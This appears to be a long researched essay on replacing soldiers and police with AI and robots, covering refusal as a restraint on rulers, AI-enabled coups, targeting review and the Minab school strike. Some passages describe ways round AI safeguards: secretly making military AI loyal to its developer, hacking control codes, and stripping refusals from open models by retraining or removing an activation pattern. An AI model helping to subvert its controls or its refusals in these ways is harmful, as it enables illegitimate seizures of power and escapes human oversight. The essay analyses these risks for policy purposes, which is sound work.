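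An automated force has few people to take over when its systems fail. If the invented force lost its software and robots for a day, its 270 remaining staff could handle only about 80 of the 1,000 cases by hand, even if every one of them could do every job. It would need about 1,660 people to keep handling half the cases during an outage. The extra staff would cancel out more than 45% of the staff reduction, and they would need regular practice at work that machines normally did.

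A police force might accept a day's backlog of traffic fines during an outage, but an army cannot put off a battle, and its enemy is trying to cause the outage. Russian units that lost Starlink had to find people to lay cable and set up relays. The Defense Science Board found that the American military had also usually coped with the limitations of its drones by adding staff.

### Fewer people, fewer in danger, fewer who can refuse

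A machine can "replace soldiers" in three senses, which people often don't distinguish. It may reduce the total staff, the number of people exposed to danger, or the number whose consent an action needs, meaning those who could stop or seriously delay the action by refusing. These numbers can change separately. For example, a drone patrol staffed by 170 people puts no pilot at risk, but at least some of the 170 can object to a strike.

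| Deployment | Fewer people in total | Fewer people in danger | Fewer people whose consent is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American drone patrols | No, staffing grew with the patrols | Yes | Doubtful, since analysts and commanders take part as well as the crew |
| Ukraine's supply robots | Unclear, because the army is short of soldiers | Yes | Unclear |
| Maven's 20-person cell | Yes within the cell, but the wider count is unknown | Little change | Probably, within the cell |
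| ICE's apps | No, ICE added more than 12,000 staff | No sign of it | No sign of it for arrests |
| Queensland's cameras | Far fewer per fine, but probably not in total | Little change | Yes, for each fine |
| South Korea's border (planned) | At the guard posts, partly by moving people | Yes | Probably, at the guard posts |

The evidence is best for the reduction in danger, which is also what armies most often want. South Korea's army chief proposed using robots for dangerous missions in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between the two Koreas, after a North Korean landmine injured three soldiers in September 2026. Bahk (2026), in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*, notes that the authorities are studying how to do this safely, because a robot could cross the demarcation line by accident. Someone would have to watch for accidental crossings, but could do so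 from a safer place.

Evidence that total staff has fallen is harder to find. Maven's result comes from an exercise, and the savings at Beale and on the Korean border are still only planned. Where a system has been in use for years, as with American drones, the number of cases has grown along with the automation.

Consent is the hardest of the three to count, because a person can formally have a say but little influence in practice. An analyst told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the people watching drone video could, in some circumstances, tell the crew to abort a strike. Another said that when events moved fast, military staff would "cut the screener out entirely", which left fewer people with a say even though the total staff was the same.

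In the hypothetical force, automation reduces the number of people who decide cases from 63 to three, each with about 90 seconds per case, and the number who act on those decisions from 2,000 to 200. Queensland already needs few people to issue a traffic fine, since two reviewers can approve one without an officer stopping the car. An arrest still requires officers who are willing to physically detain someone.

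## Does needing many people restrain those in command?

An order to fire on a crowd is useless without soldiers who are willing to shoot. The refusal argument holds that this restrains rulers, and that automation could remove the restraint:

1. Using force on a large scale has always needed many people.
2. Those people can refuse.
3. Refusals, or the fear of them, have stopped rulers from doing things they would otherwise have done.
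4. Machines do not refuse unless someone builds them to.
5. So a ruler who replaces people with machines is less restrained.

Needing many people could restrain a ruler even if troops rarely refuse orders, because a ruler who expects them to refuse may never give the order. Historians then have no refusal to find, which makes the restraint hard to measure.

### Coups, policing and repression

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the argument to seizures of power. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that fully replaced soldiers could obey one person. This would require AI far more capable than anything available in 2025, according to the paper, but it would not require a conspiracy. In one scenario, a military rushes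 to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority if they conflict.

A plotter would not need every robot. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that a coup succeeds when everyone in the military comes to believe that everyone else has accepted it. It would be enough for 10% of the machines to follow the plotter if the other 90% were set to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

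Tokson argues that automating a police force reduces the number of officers a commander has to win over. In the extreme case, one person could dominate an area without any human allies. An automated force also has fewer employees who might tell the public about abuses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracies need people to carry out repressive orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. In democracies, his main fear is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He still wants democracies to have military AI, which Anthropic sells.

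### Leipzig and Beijing, 1989

On October 9, 1989, East Germany's government had about 8,000 police, secret police, soldiers and factory militia under orders to break up the Monday demonstration in Leipzig and arrest its leaders, according to Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* ("Police methods can no longer deal with this phenomenon"). The police had expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 came, about nine for every member of the security forces. At 6:35 p.m. the forces switched to protecting themselves.

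Accounts differ on who called off the operation. According to the Runde Ecke museum in Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, the police chief suggested a retreat, and the acting local party secretary made the decision on his own authority because he could not reach the country's leader, Erich Honecker, by phone. In Hertle's account, the police chief first got a decision from the interior minister in Berlin. Either way, senior officials made the choice, and Hertle thinks the size of the crowd broke their will.

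People lower down had refused too, more quietly. Only one battalion of the factory militia arrived at full strength. Five companies had between 40% and 58% of their members, and the rest had stayed at home or changed sides.

Robots would all have turned up, but they might not have changed the outcome, because the ministry's chief of staff, watching live pictures in Berlin, saw no way to push so many people off the ring road. The officials would still have had to choose between retreating and ordering a massacre, but they would not have had to wonder whether anyone would carry out the order.

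Five months earlier, a Chinese general had refused much more openly and achieved less. On May 18, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, left a Beijing hospital to receive his orders. He was to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital to enforce martial law against mass protests. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) is a transcript of his court martial, where he testified that he had called the protests a political matter needing a political solution. In combat the lines are clear, he said, but in Beijing soldiers and ordinary people would be mixed. He was unwilling to take part, and told his superiors that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

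Xu had passed the order on to his army by telephone, and Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, reports that fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the army after all. By then Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided to remove him, and the army set out without him. Beijing residents blocked its way on May 20, but two weeks later troops shot their way into the city and killed at least several hundred people.

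A refusal stops an order only if the ruler cannot find a replacement in time. Replacing one general took a night, but nobody could have replaced half a militia company in the hour before the march.

Time also mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and members barricaded the doors and pushed soldiers back. Tokson describes how one soldier backed down after an opposition spokeswoman grabbed his rifle and asked whether he was ashamed of himself. The soldiers did not mutiny, but they were reluctant to hurt anyone, and within about three hours enough members had got inside to vote against martial law.

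### What the data on defections show

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Security forces defected, meaning they stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

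Their most quoted result is that defections made a nonviolent campaign "forty-six times more likely to succeed". This is a ratio of odds, and the change in probability is much smaller. Leaving aside partial successes, a campaign with an even chance of success without defections would have about a 98% chance with them, nearly double. Nennstiel's *Interacting with Security Forces* (2025) cites a later analysis by the same two researchers that puts the increase at nearly 60%.

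Neither figure proves that defections cause success, because soldiers may abandon a government that is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data do not show which came first. Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large defection. In violent campaigns, defections made no significant difference.

Stephan and Chenoweth expected peaceful campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no significant effect. This may be because the two types of campaign produce different kinds of disloyalty. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and switching sides were more likely in violent campaigns.

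Shirking may be the most useful kind of refusal, though it is easy to overlook. Police ordered to disperse a protest can watch it instead. A government that can put one general on trial would struggle to punish thousands of people for being slow.

Protesters can also encourage soldiers and police to disobey. Nennstiel describes how they talked to soldiers on the streets of Czechoslovakia in 1968, made contacts in police stations after being arrested in Serbia, and sent encrypted messages to members of the security forces in Belarus in 2020 and Myanmar in 2021. Part of their task was to correct what commanders had told the troops about the protesters. With an automated force, they would have to find and persuade whoever gives the machines their orders.

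### When people obeyed

In July 1942, the commander of a German reserve police battalion offered to excuse any of his older men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. The organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda also needed many people to carry it out, and the political scientist Scott Straus estimates that around 200,000 took part, many of them with machetes.

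Soldiers seem most likely to refuse orders when they see the people in front of them as their own. If so, automation would remove more protection from a country's majority than from a minority the troops already despise. Repression in Xinjiang relied on a huge number of police and officials, but this did little to protect the Uyghurs.

Governments can also make refusal less likely without new technology, by dividing their security forces into specialised units. According to research summarised in Peace Science Digest, moving from minimal to moderate specialisation in an average country cuts the likelihood of defection from 76% to 14%.

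Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* found that the success rate of nonviolent movements has fallen since 2001, before any government had a robot army. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that about 90% of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010. The decline has many possible causes, but it suggests that refusal to follow orders was already a weak restraint in many countries. Such refusal has sometimes prevented a massacre, but it is not reliable.

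### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers also have to worry about the people who do obey. Most dictators fall to their close supporters rather than to protesters, according to the study *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to depose one, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

Suppose that control of the state is worth 100 to the generals, that a failed coup would cost them 50, and that a coup would succeed with probability p. To keep them loyal, the ruler has to give them at least what they could expect to gain from a coup:

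100 × p − 50 × (1 − p)

If the army has a 20% chance of success against the ruler, the generals' expected gain from trying is −20, so the ruler need not pay them anything extra. At 60%, their expected gain is 40, and the ruler has to give them that much in money, privileges or influence. The same bargaining power lets the generals demand not to be sent against crowds.

The dilemma may be less severe than this suggests. The political scientists Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in 2015 that officers who overthrow a ruler also inherit the ruler's enemies. If the country faces a strong foreign threat, taking power is worth less to them, so they have more reason to stay loyal.

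Dictators now depend on a coalition of supporters who can abandon them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator would not have to buy the loyalty of robots, which have no use for rewards. A dictator whose police and army were machines that followed every order could do without much of that coalition.

But people would still build the machines, update their software and hold the codes that control them. Forethought warns that a developer could secretly make military AI loyal to itself, or that someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take over many machines at once. A general who plans a coup has to persuade or deceive thousands of soldiers, any of whom might report the plot, while someone with the control codes might not need to persuade anyone. In terms of the formula, fewer people would be able to attempt a coup, but their chance of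 success could be much higher.

A careful ruler might therefore split control between several suppliers and require several officials to approve large operations. That would make a coup harder, but it would also bring back people who can refuse to cooperate.

### Face recognition and protest in China

Surveillance can affect how often soldiers face the choice. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied almost 3 million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in news reports from 2014 to 2020. It found that local authorities bought more face recognition software in the quarter after unrest in their area, and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

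It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, because police bought the software where they expected trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is not affected by police purchases. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in areas that had already bought a lot of face recognition than in areas that had not. The companies that won the contracts also benefited, producing about 49% more software products over the next two years.

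This is good evidence that the authorities buy face recognition in response to protest, and weaker evidence that it reduces protest. The areas that bought the most may have differed in other ways, such as having more active police. The unrest data come from news reports, and officials who buy cameras after a protest may try harder to keep the next one out of the news. The study also cannot show whether the cameras kept people at home or police had already arrested the organisers. Tokson mentions early evidence that people protest less once agencies acquire AI surveillance, but this may be the same study.

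Police still had to make the arrests, so the software did not replace anyone who might have refused an order. But the study suggests that surveillance can keep crowds small. The 8,000 men in Leipzig could probably have dispersed 5,000 marchers without shooting, so their commanders would not have had to find out which men were willing to fire.

Later evidence is mixed. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and police afterwards traced some of them through their phones. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2025, about 45% more than a year earlier. Most were about local grievances such as unpaid wages, and the government often tolerates protests of this kind. Surveillance has not ended protest in China,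 though there might have been more without it.

The same economists also found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese face recognition in years of domestic unrest.

### Engineers, suppliers and mechanics

Automation also gives some new people a chance to refuse. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work and Maven kept growing. Suppliers can refuse too, but their power to cut off a customer varies greatly, as Starlink's and Microsoft's customers found.

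Unlike a soldier, an engineer can refuse years in advance, and risks being fired rather than court-martialed. But the engineer has to guess how a customer will use the system, while a soldier can see the person he is ordered to shoot. An engineer's refusal also comes too late to affect a copy the customer already has, as with Claude at the Pentagon.

Mechanics keep their influence longer because drones need constant repairs. A strike could ground a drone fleet within weeks, but a crackdown may be over in a night.

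AI may also reduce the number of engineers who could refuse. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code. Forethought worries that a company's leaders could eventually develop military systems without human staff, who might object or tell the public.

### Models trained to refuse

Developers can also train AI systems to refuse. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether those in power can be held to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude may decline to help,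 but it should not resist being shut down or retrained.

Forethought similarly proposes that developers train military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a domestic uprising.

Training AI models to refuse to help with a massacre could, if it worked, be a stronger restraint than human conscience. In the Leipzig militia, some men reported for duty and others stayed at home. Every copy of a model has the same training, so if one copy reliably refused, the others probably would too. However, someone who found a way around the refusal in one copy could use it on all of them.

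There are easier ways to get around a model's refusals. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights (its internal numbers) can retrain it. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could largely switch off refusals in 13 openly available chat models by removing a single pattern from each model's internal activity. Developers also keep versions with few safeguards for their own staff. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

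Many of the machines that use force cannot understand an order. A drone's tracking software, for example, will follow an ambulance as readily as a tank. Any refusal would have to come from the system that assigns the targets. Even a capable model might have too little information to refuse, since a request for the current addresses of 500 people could be for a vaccination campaign or a purge.

A rule to obey the law can also fail when people disagree about what the law is. According to Torigian, some people in the Chinese military believed in May 1989 that the martial law order needed signatures from three leaders, including Zhao Ziyang, who had declined to enforce martial law. A law-abiding robot would have had to settle that question before deciding whether to move. East Germany's march was illegal, so a robot that followed only the law might have helped break it up.

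### Who writes the rules?

The objection to a supplier's veto applies here too. Nobody elected the people at Anthropic who decide what Claude should count as illegitimate, yet they could influence which orders a government can carry out. Soldiers are not elected either, but there are many of them, they hold different views, and no single person decides what they all consider wrong.

Forethought considers three ways to settle unclear cases and finds a danger in each. Training the AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules would give those writers too much power, because they might have intentions that nobody else could detect. A committee could interpret the rules, but if every machine deferred to the committee, its members could stage a coup. An AI that judged for itself might act on a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought mainly recommends testing the rules in advance on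 as many odd cases as possible.

An elected legislature could write the rules in public, which would answer much of the objection in a working democracy. This would not help people in a dictatorship, where the ruler would write the rules or have a model built without any. Training models to refuse is therefore most promising where courts and elections already restrain the government. It could still matter a great deal there, because a would-be autocrat would have to change the machines before using them, and other people might notice in time.

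### Do cheap drones help governments or their opponents?

An obvious objection to the refusal argument is that a government's opponents can buy machines too. In late 2023, groups fighting Myanmar's military government used civilian drones with improvised bombs to help capture scores of army posts. Syrian rebels used home-built drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Machines also help small states, as Ukraine's defence shows.

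*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a drone swarm currently costs much less than protection against one. That helps the attacker, whether it is a rebel group, an invading army or a government hunting its opponents. The advantage may be temporary. Myanmar's army bought drones and jammers of its own, and by 2025 it was retaking towns.

Amodei argues that once very powerful AI exists, only comparably powerful AI will be able to counter it. Even if several countries had such AI and none could defeat the others, he adds, each could still repress its own people, who would have nothing similar. His argument is persuasive if AI becomes as powerful as he expects and governments control access to it, but it does not apply to a conflict fought with drones that anyone can buy online.

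Even so, drones are a poor substitute for soldiers who refuse orders. They help people who are prepared to fight a war, and in Stephan and Chenoweth's data, violent campaigns succeeded about half as often as nonviolent ones. Unarmed demonstrators gain little from drones held by a militia elsewhere.

### Would machines commit fewer abuses?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better in war than people. A military robot does not panic or want revenge for a dead friend, and like a police robot it can wait before shooting. American marines killed 24 civilians in the Iraqi town of Haditha in 2005 after a roadside bomb killed one of their comrades. In an American military survey of more than 1,700 soldiers and marines in Iraq the following year, about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger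 were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

Tokson would also limit police robots' use of non-deadly force, because robots do not feel the fear, pain and stress that can excuse an officer.

This is a serious argument for machines where commanders want to obey the law and their troops sometimes break it. It does not apply when the commander orders the abuse. In the 1968 massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, American soldiers who had recently lost comrades killed hundreds of villagers, and their officers had told them to. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. Robots would not have killed out of revenge, but they would have followed the officers' orders unless someone had built them to refuse, and a robot helicopter would not have landed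 to protect the villagers.

No army or police force has used autonomous machines on civilians widely enough for anyone to compare their record with that of human troops. Whether machines would harm fewer civilians probably depends on which kinds of abuse are more common in a given country. A well-run army with strict rules and frightened young soldiers might harm fewer civilians with machines. But if a government plans to attack its own people, the public is safer with soldiers who might disobey than with robots that reliably follow orders.

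## Human control when few people supervise many decisions

Armies and police forces that use AI usually promise that a person will make the final decision. Even if the system cannot act without that person's formal approval, they have real control only if they would probably notice a bad recommendation and could stop it from being carried out.

To have real control, a reviewer needs time to examine the case, information that does not come from the system that made the recommendation, the competence to judge the case, and the freedom to say no without being penalized. The daily arrest target in Oregon, for example, gave ICE agents a reason to accept doubtful leads.

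The share of flagged cases that reviewers reject gives a rough idea of how much control they have. Queensland's human reviewers seem to have rejected about 96% of what the traffic software flagged, judging by how few cases led to fines. They could usually see in the picture whether a driver was holding a phone. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the software is good or that reviewers aren't really looking. An army could find out by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images.

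### Forty-five seconds a target

A US officer told Katrina Manson about approving up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, an Israeli officer who used Lavender reported spending 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the target was male.

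These figures leave out the work done before approval. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the United States has built its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A 45-second approval may therefore follow years of other people's work. But a missile launcher that appeared an hour ago has not been through this process, so those 45 seconds may be much of the human attention it gets.

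The Lavender figure is also disputed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later reporting by The Washington Post and conclude that officers probably had more than seconds to decide on a strike. They attribute the errors to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The Israeli officer's account suggests that lack of time was not the only problem. The officer handled "dozens" of targets a day, and 50 targets at 20 seconds each take only about 17 minutes. More time would have helped only if the officer had had something to check besides the target's sex.

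A slower review would not need many more people. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Approving 5,000 targets at 45 seconds each takes about eight people working eight-hour shifts. At two minutes each it takes 21 people, and at ten minutes about 104. With enough reviewers working in parallel, the ten-minute review would delay each strike by only about nine minutes. A missile launcher could escape in that time, though buildings and other fixed targets would remain.

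### An arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing about $3,800 worth of watches from a shop in 2018. The state police had run a blurry still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Williams. A detective put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft itself. The contractor picked Williams, and a magistrate signed a warrant.

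Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 the city paid $300,000 to settle a lawsuit. Its police also agreed not to arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

Several people approved a step in this case, but they all relied on the same blurry picture. Two independent checks that each miss one mistake in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but if both use the same evidence and fail on the same cases, they still miss one in ten. The contractor's choice added little as a second opinion because the software had already picked Williams for looking like the man in the video. Asking where Williams had been that day would have been a better check.

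### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. People may act on a wrong suggestion, or overlook a danger because the machine gave no alert. They can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew rejected its answer.

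In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on automation bias, based on a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features hidden. After most answers, they received advice from what the survey described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among people who knew the most.

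In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time and the survey group 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8% for cadets and 18% for the survey group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

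The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey said the adviser had been extensively tested as when it said testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the cadets' better results, but they did not test this. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the survey three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce, so the public had more reason to take advice.

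Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, according to the paper. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analyzed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The test may also make people look more careful than they would be at work. Everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but a Maven user sees the software's yellow box first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found in a 2021 experiment that the order matters. They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, ask for the suggestion, or wait for it. These obstacles made people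 less likely to accept wrong suggestions, though they still accepted some. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a military that asked its officers which version they preferred might well choose a less effective one.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti similarly conclude that the most effective designs push people to verify the output independently, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

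Motivation seems to matter as well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. The evidence was much weaker when experts did the kind of work they normally do, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts this way. Targeting officers are also experts, but an officer who has to get through 80 targets an hour has much the same reason to hurry as an online worker.

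More accurate software can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. An upgrade then cuts the mistakes to 25, but the reviewers have come to trust the software and catch only five, so 20 still get through.

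### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had just told parents to collect their children because the war had started. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April, an Iranian prosecutor put the death toll at 156. Boys had classes on the ground floor, though many reports call it a girls' school, and by the prosecutor's count more boys than girls died.

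The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. It had been separate from the compound since 2016, and satellite pictures showed the dividing walls, the school's own entrance and a playground. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American records still listed the site as military. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the first stages of the American military's damage assessment had indicated within a week of the strike that the United States was responsible. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame.

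The earliest explanation for the strike was outdated intelligence. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists, saying analysts had missed the changes at the site or failed to record them. The sources also pointed out that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, not for fixed sites like the base at Minab. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare new satellite pictures with old ones. Klare cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

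In July, CNN's sources described repeated warnings that the intelligence was outdated and needed rechecking. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that senior officers ignored these warnings.

Reliance on AI drew more attention in September, when Bloomberg reported officials' accounts of the Pentagon's investigation. According to the summary of that report in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but the information never reached the main targeting database. The investigators also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*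 (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, thinks a person still made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

All three explanations can be true. The mistake began with a wrong record, the warnings were a chance to correct it, and a slower process might have offered another. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its databases did not show where the embassy had moved. The bombing killed three people. In that case too, an intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand.

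More time alone would probably not have saved the school, because a reviewer would have seen the same wrong label in the database after ten minutes as after 45 seconds. A recent satellite picture or an internet search would have been far more useful, but when a headquarters has 1,000 targets to strike in a day, fewer of them will get that extra search. Palantir could be right that its software worked as designed, because software can display an old record as clearly as a new one. A rule that blocks any fixed target nobody has checked in the past year would be easy to program, but Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them.

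The Pentagon announced an independent investigation in March, and Central Command received the findings in April. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant images and intelligence. One of CNN's sources said that Central Command had blocked anyone from looking into the strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced that third stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years.

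According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26. Public accounts of AI's role therefore depend mostly on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect the software and others the analysts. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, even though other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides.

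### Who is responsible?

If an officer approved the Minab target based on a wrong record that they had no reason to doubt, it would be unfair to put most of the blame on that officer. A court cannot punish software, and the software's supplier can answer that the military entered the data. The head of Palantir's British business says the militaries that use its products are responsible for the decision, according to MyJoyOnline. The analysts who should have corrected the record may have changed jobs years ago.

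Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes a related danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The usual reply is that there is no gap in responsibility, because commanders remain liable for the attacks they order, whatever tools their staff use. Commanders decide how many targets an hour their staff must approve, how old the records can be and how many errors to accept. A commander who sets a pace too fast for anyone to check the targets can be held responsible for that choice, even if no single approval was negligent. By the same reasoning, if commanders knew that one in ten of the people Lavender marked was not a militant, as Israeli officers have said, they bear more responsibility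 than the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name.

This is a good answer to who should be liable, but it is hard to apply. Investigators need to know what the software recommended and what the reviewer saw. In March 2026 a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The standard of care is also unclear. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, says Australia's targeting doctrine does not settle what a soldier must do with only seconds to authorise a recommendation from an ally's AI.

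Punishment may also stop well below the commanders. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six other employees. A United Nations mission has found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. But unless the Pentagon publishes its own findings, outsiders will struggle to show who knew the record was out of date.

Armies could make responsibility much clearer before a strike by recording who last verified each target, when, and from what evidence. The approving officer would then have a reason to refuse a target that had not been verified recently. If a commander insisted on striking it, investigators would know whom to question.

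## What the law covers, what it misses and what is proposed

The laws of war already required the American military to check what it was bombing in Minab. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did enough, because the Pentagon has not released its findings. A governance gap exists when no binding rule covers a use of a system, or when nobody can check or enforce the rule that does. Most rules for the chain of force are older than the systems they apply to, and each covers only one or two steps.

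### Demanding data and buying it

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search someone's home or phone. For decades the amendment barely protected information that people had given to a business. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that police could get bank records and lists of dialled numbers without a warrant, because customers had voluntarily shared them with the bank or phone company. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine.

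The court has since narrowed the doctrine for phone locations. Under *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police conduct a search when they get days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the next question was whether that rule also covered a few hours of records from a company like Google.

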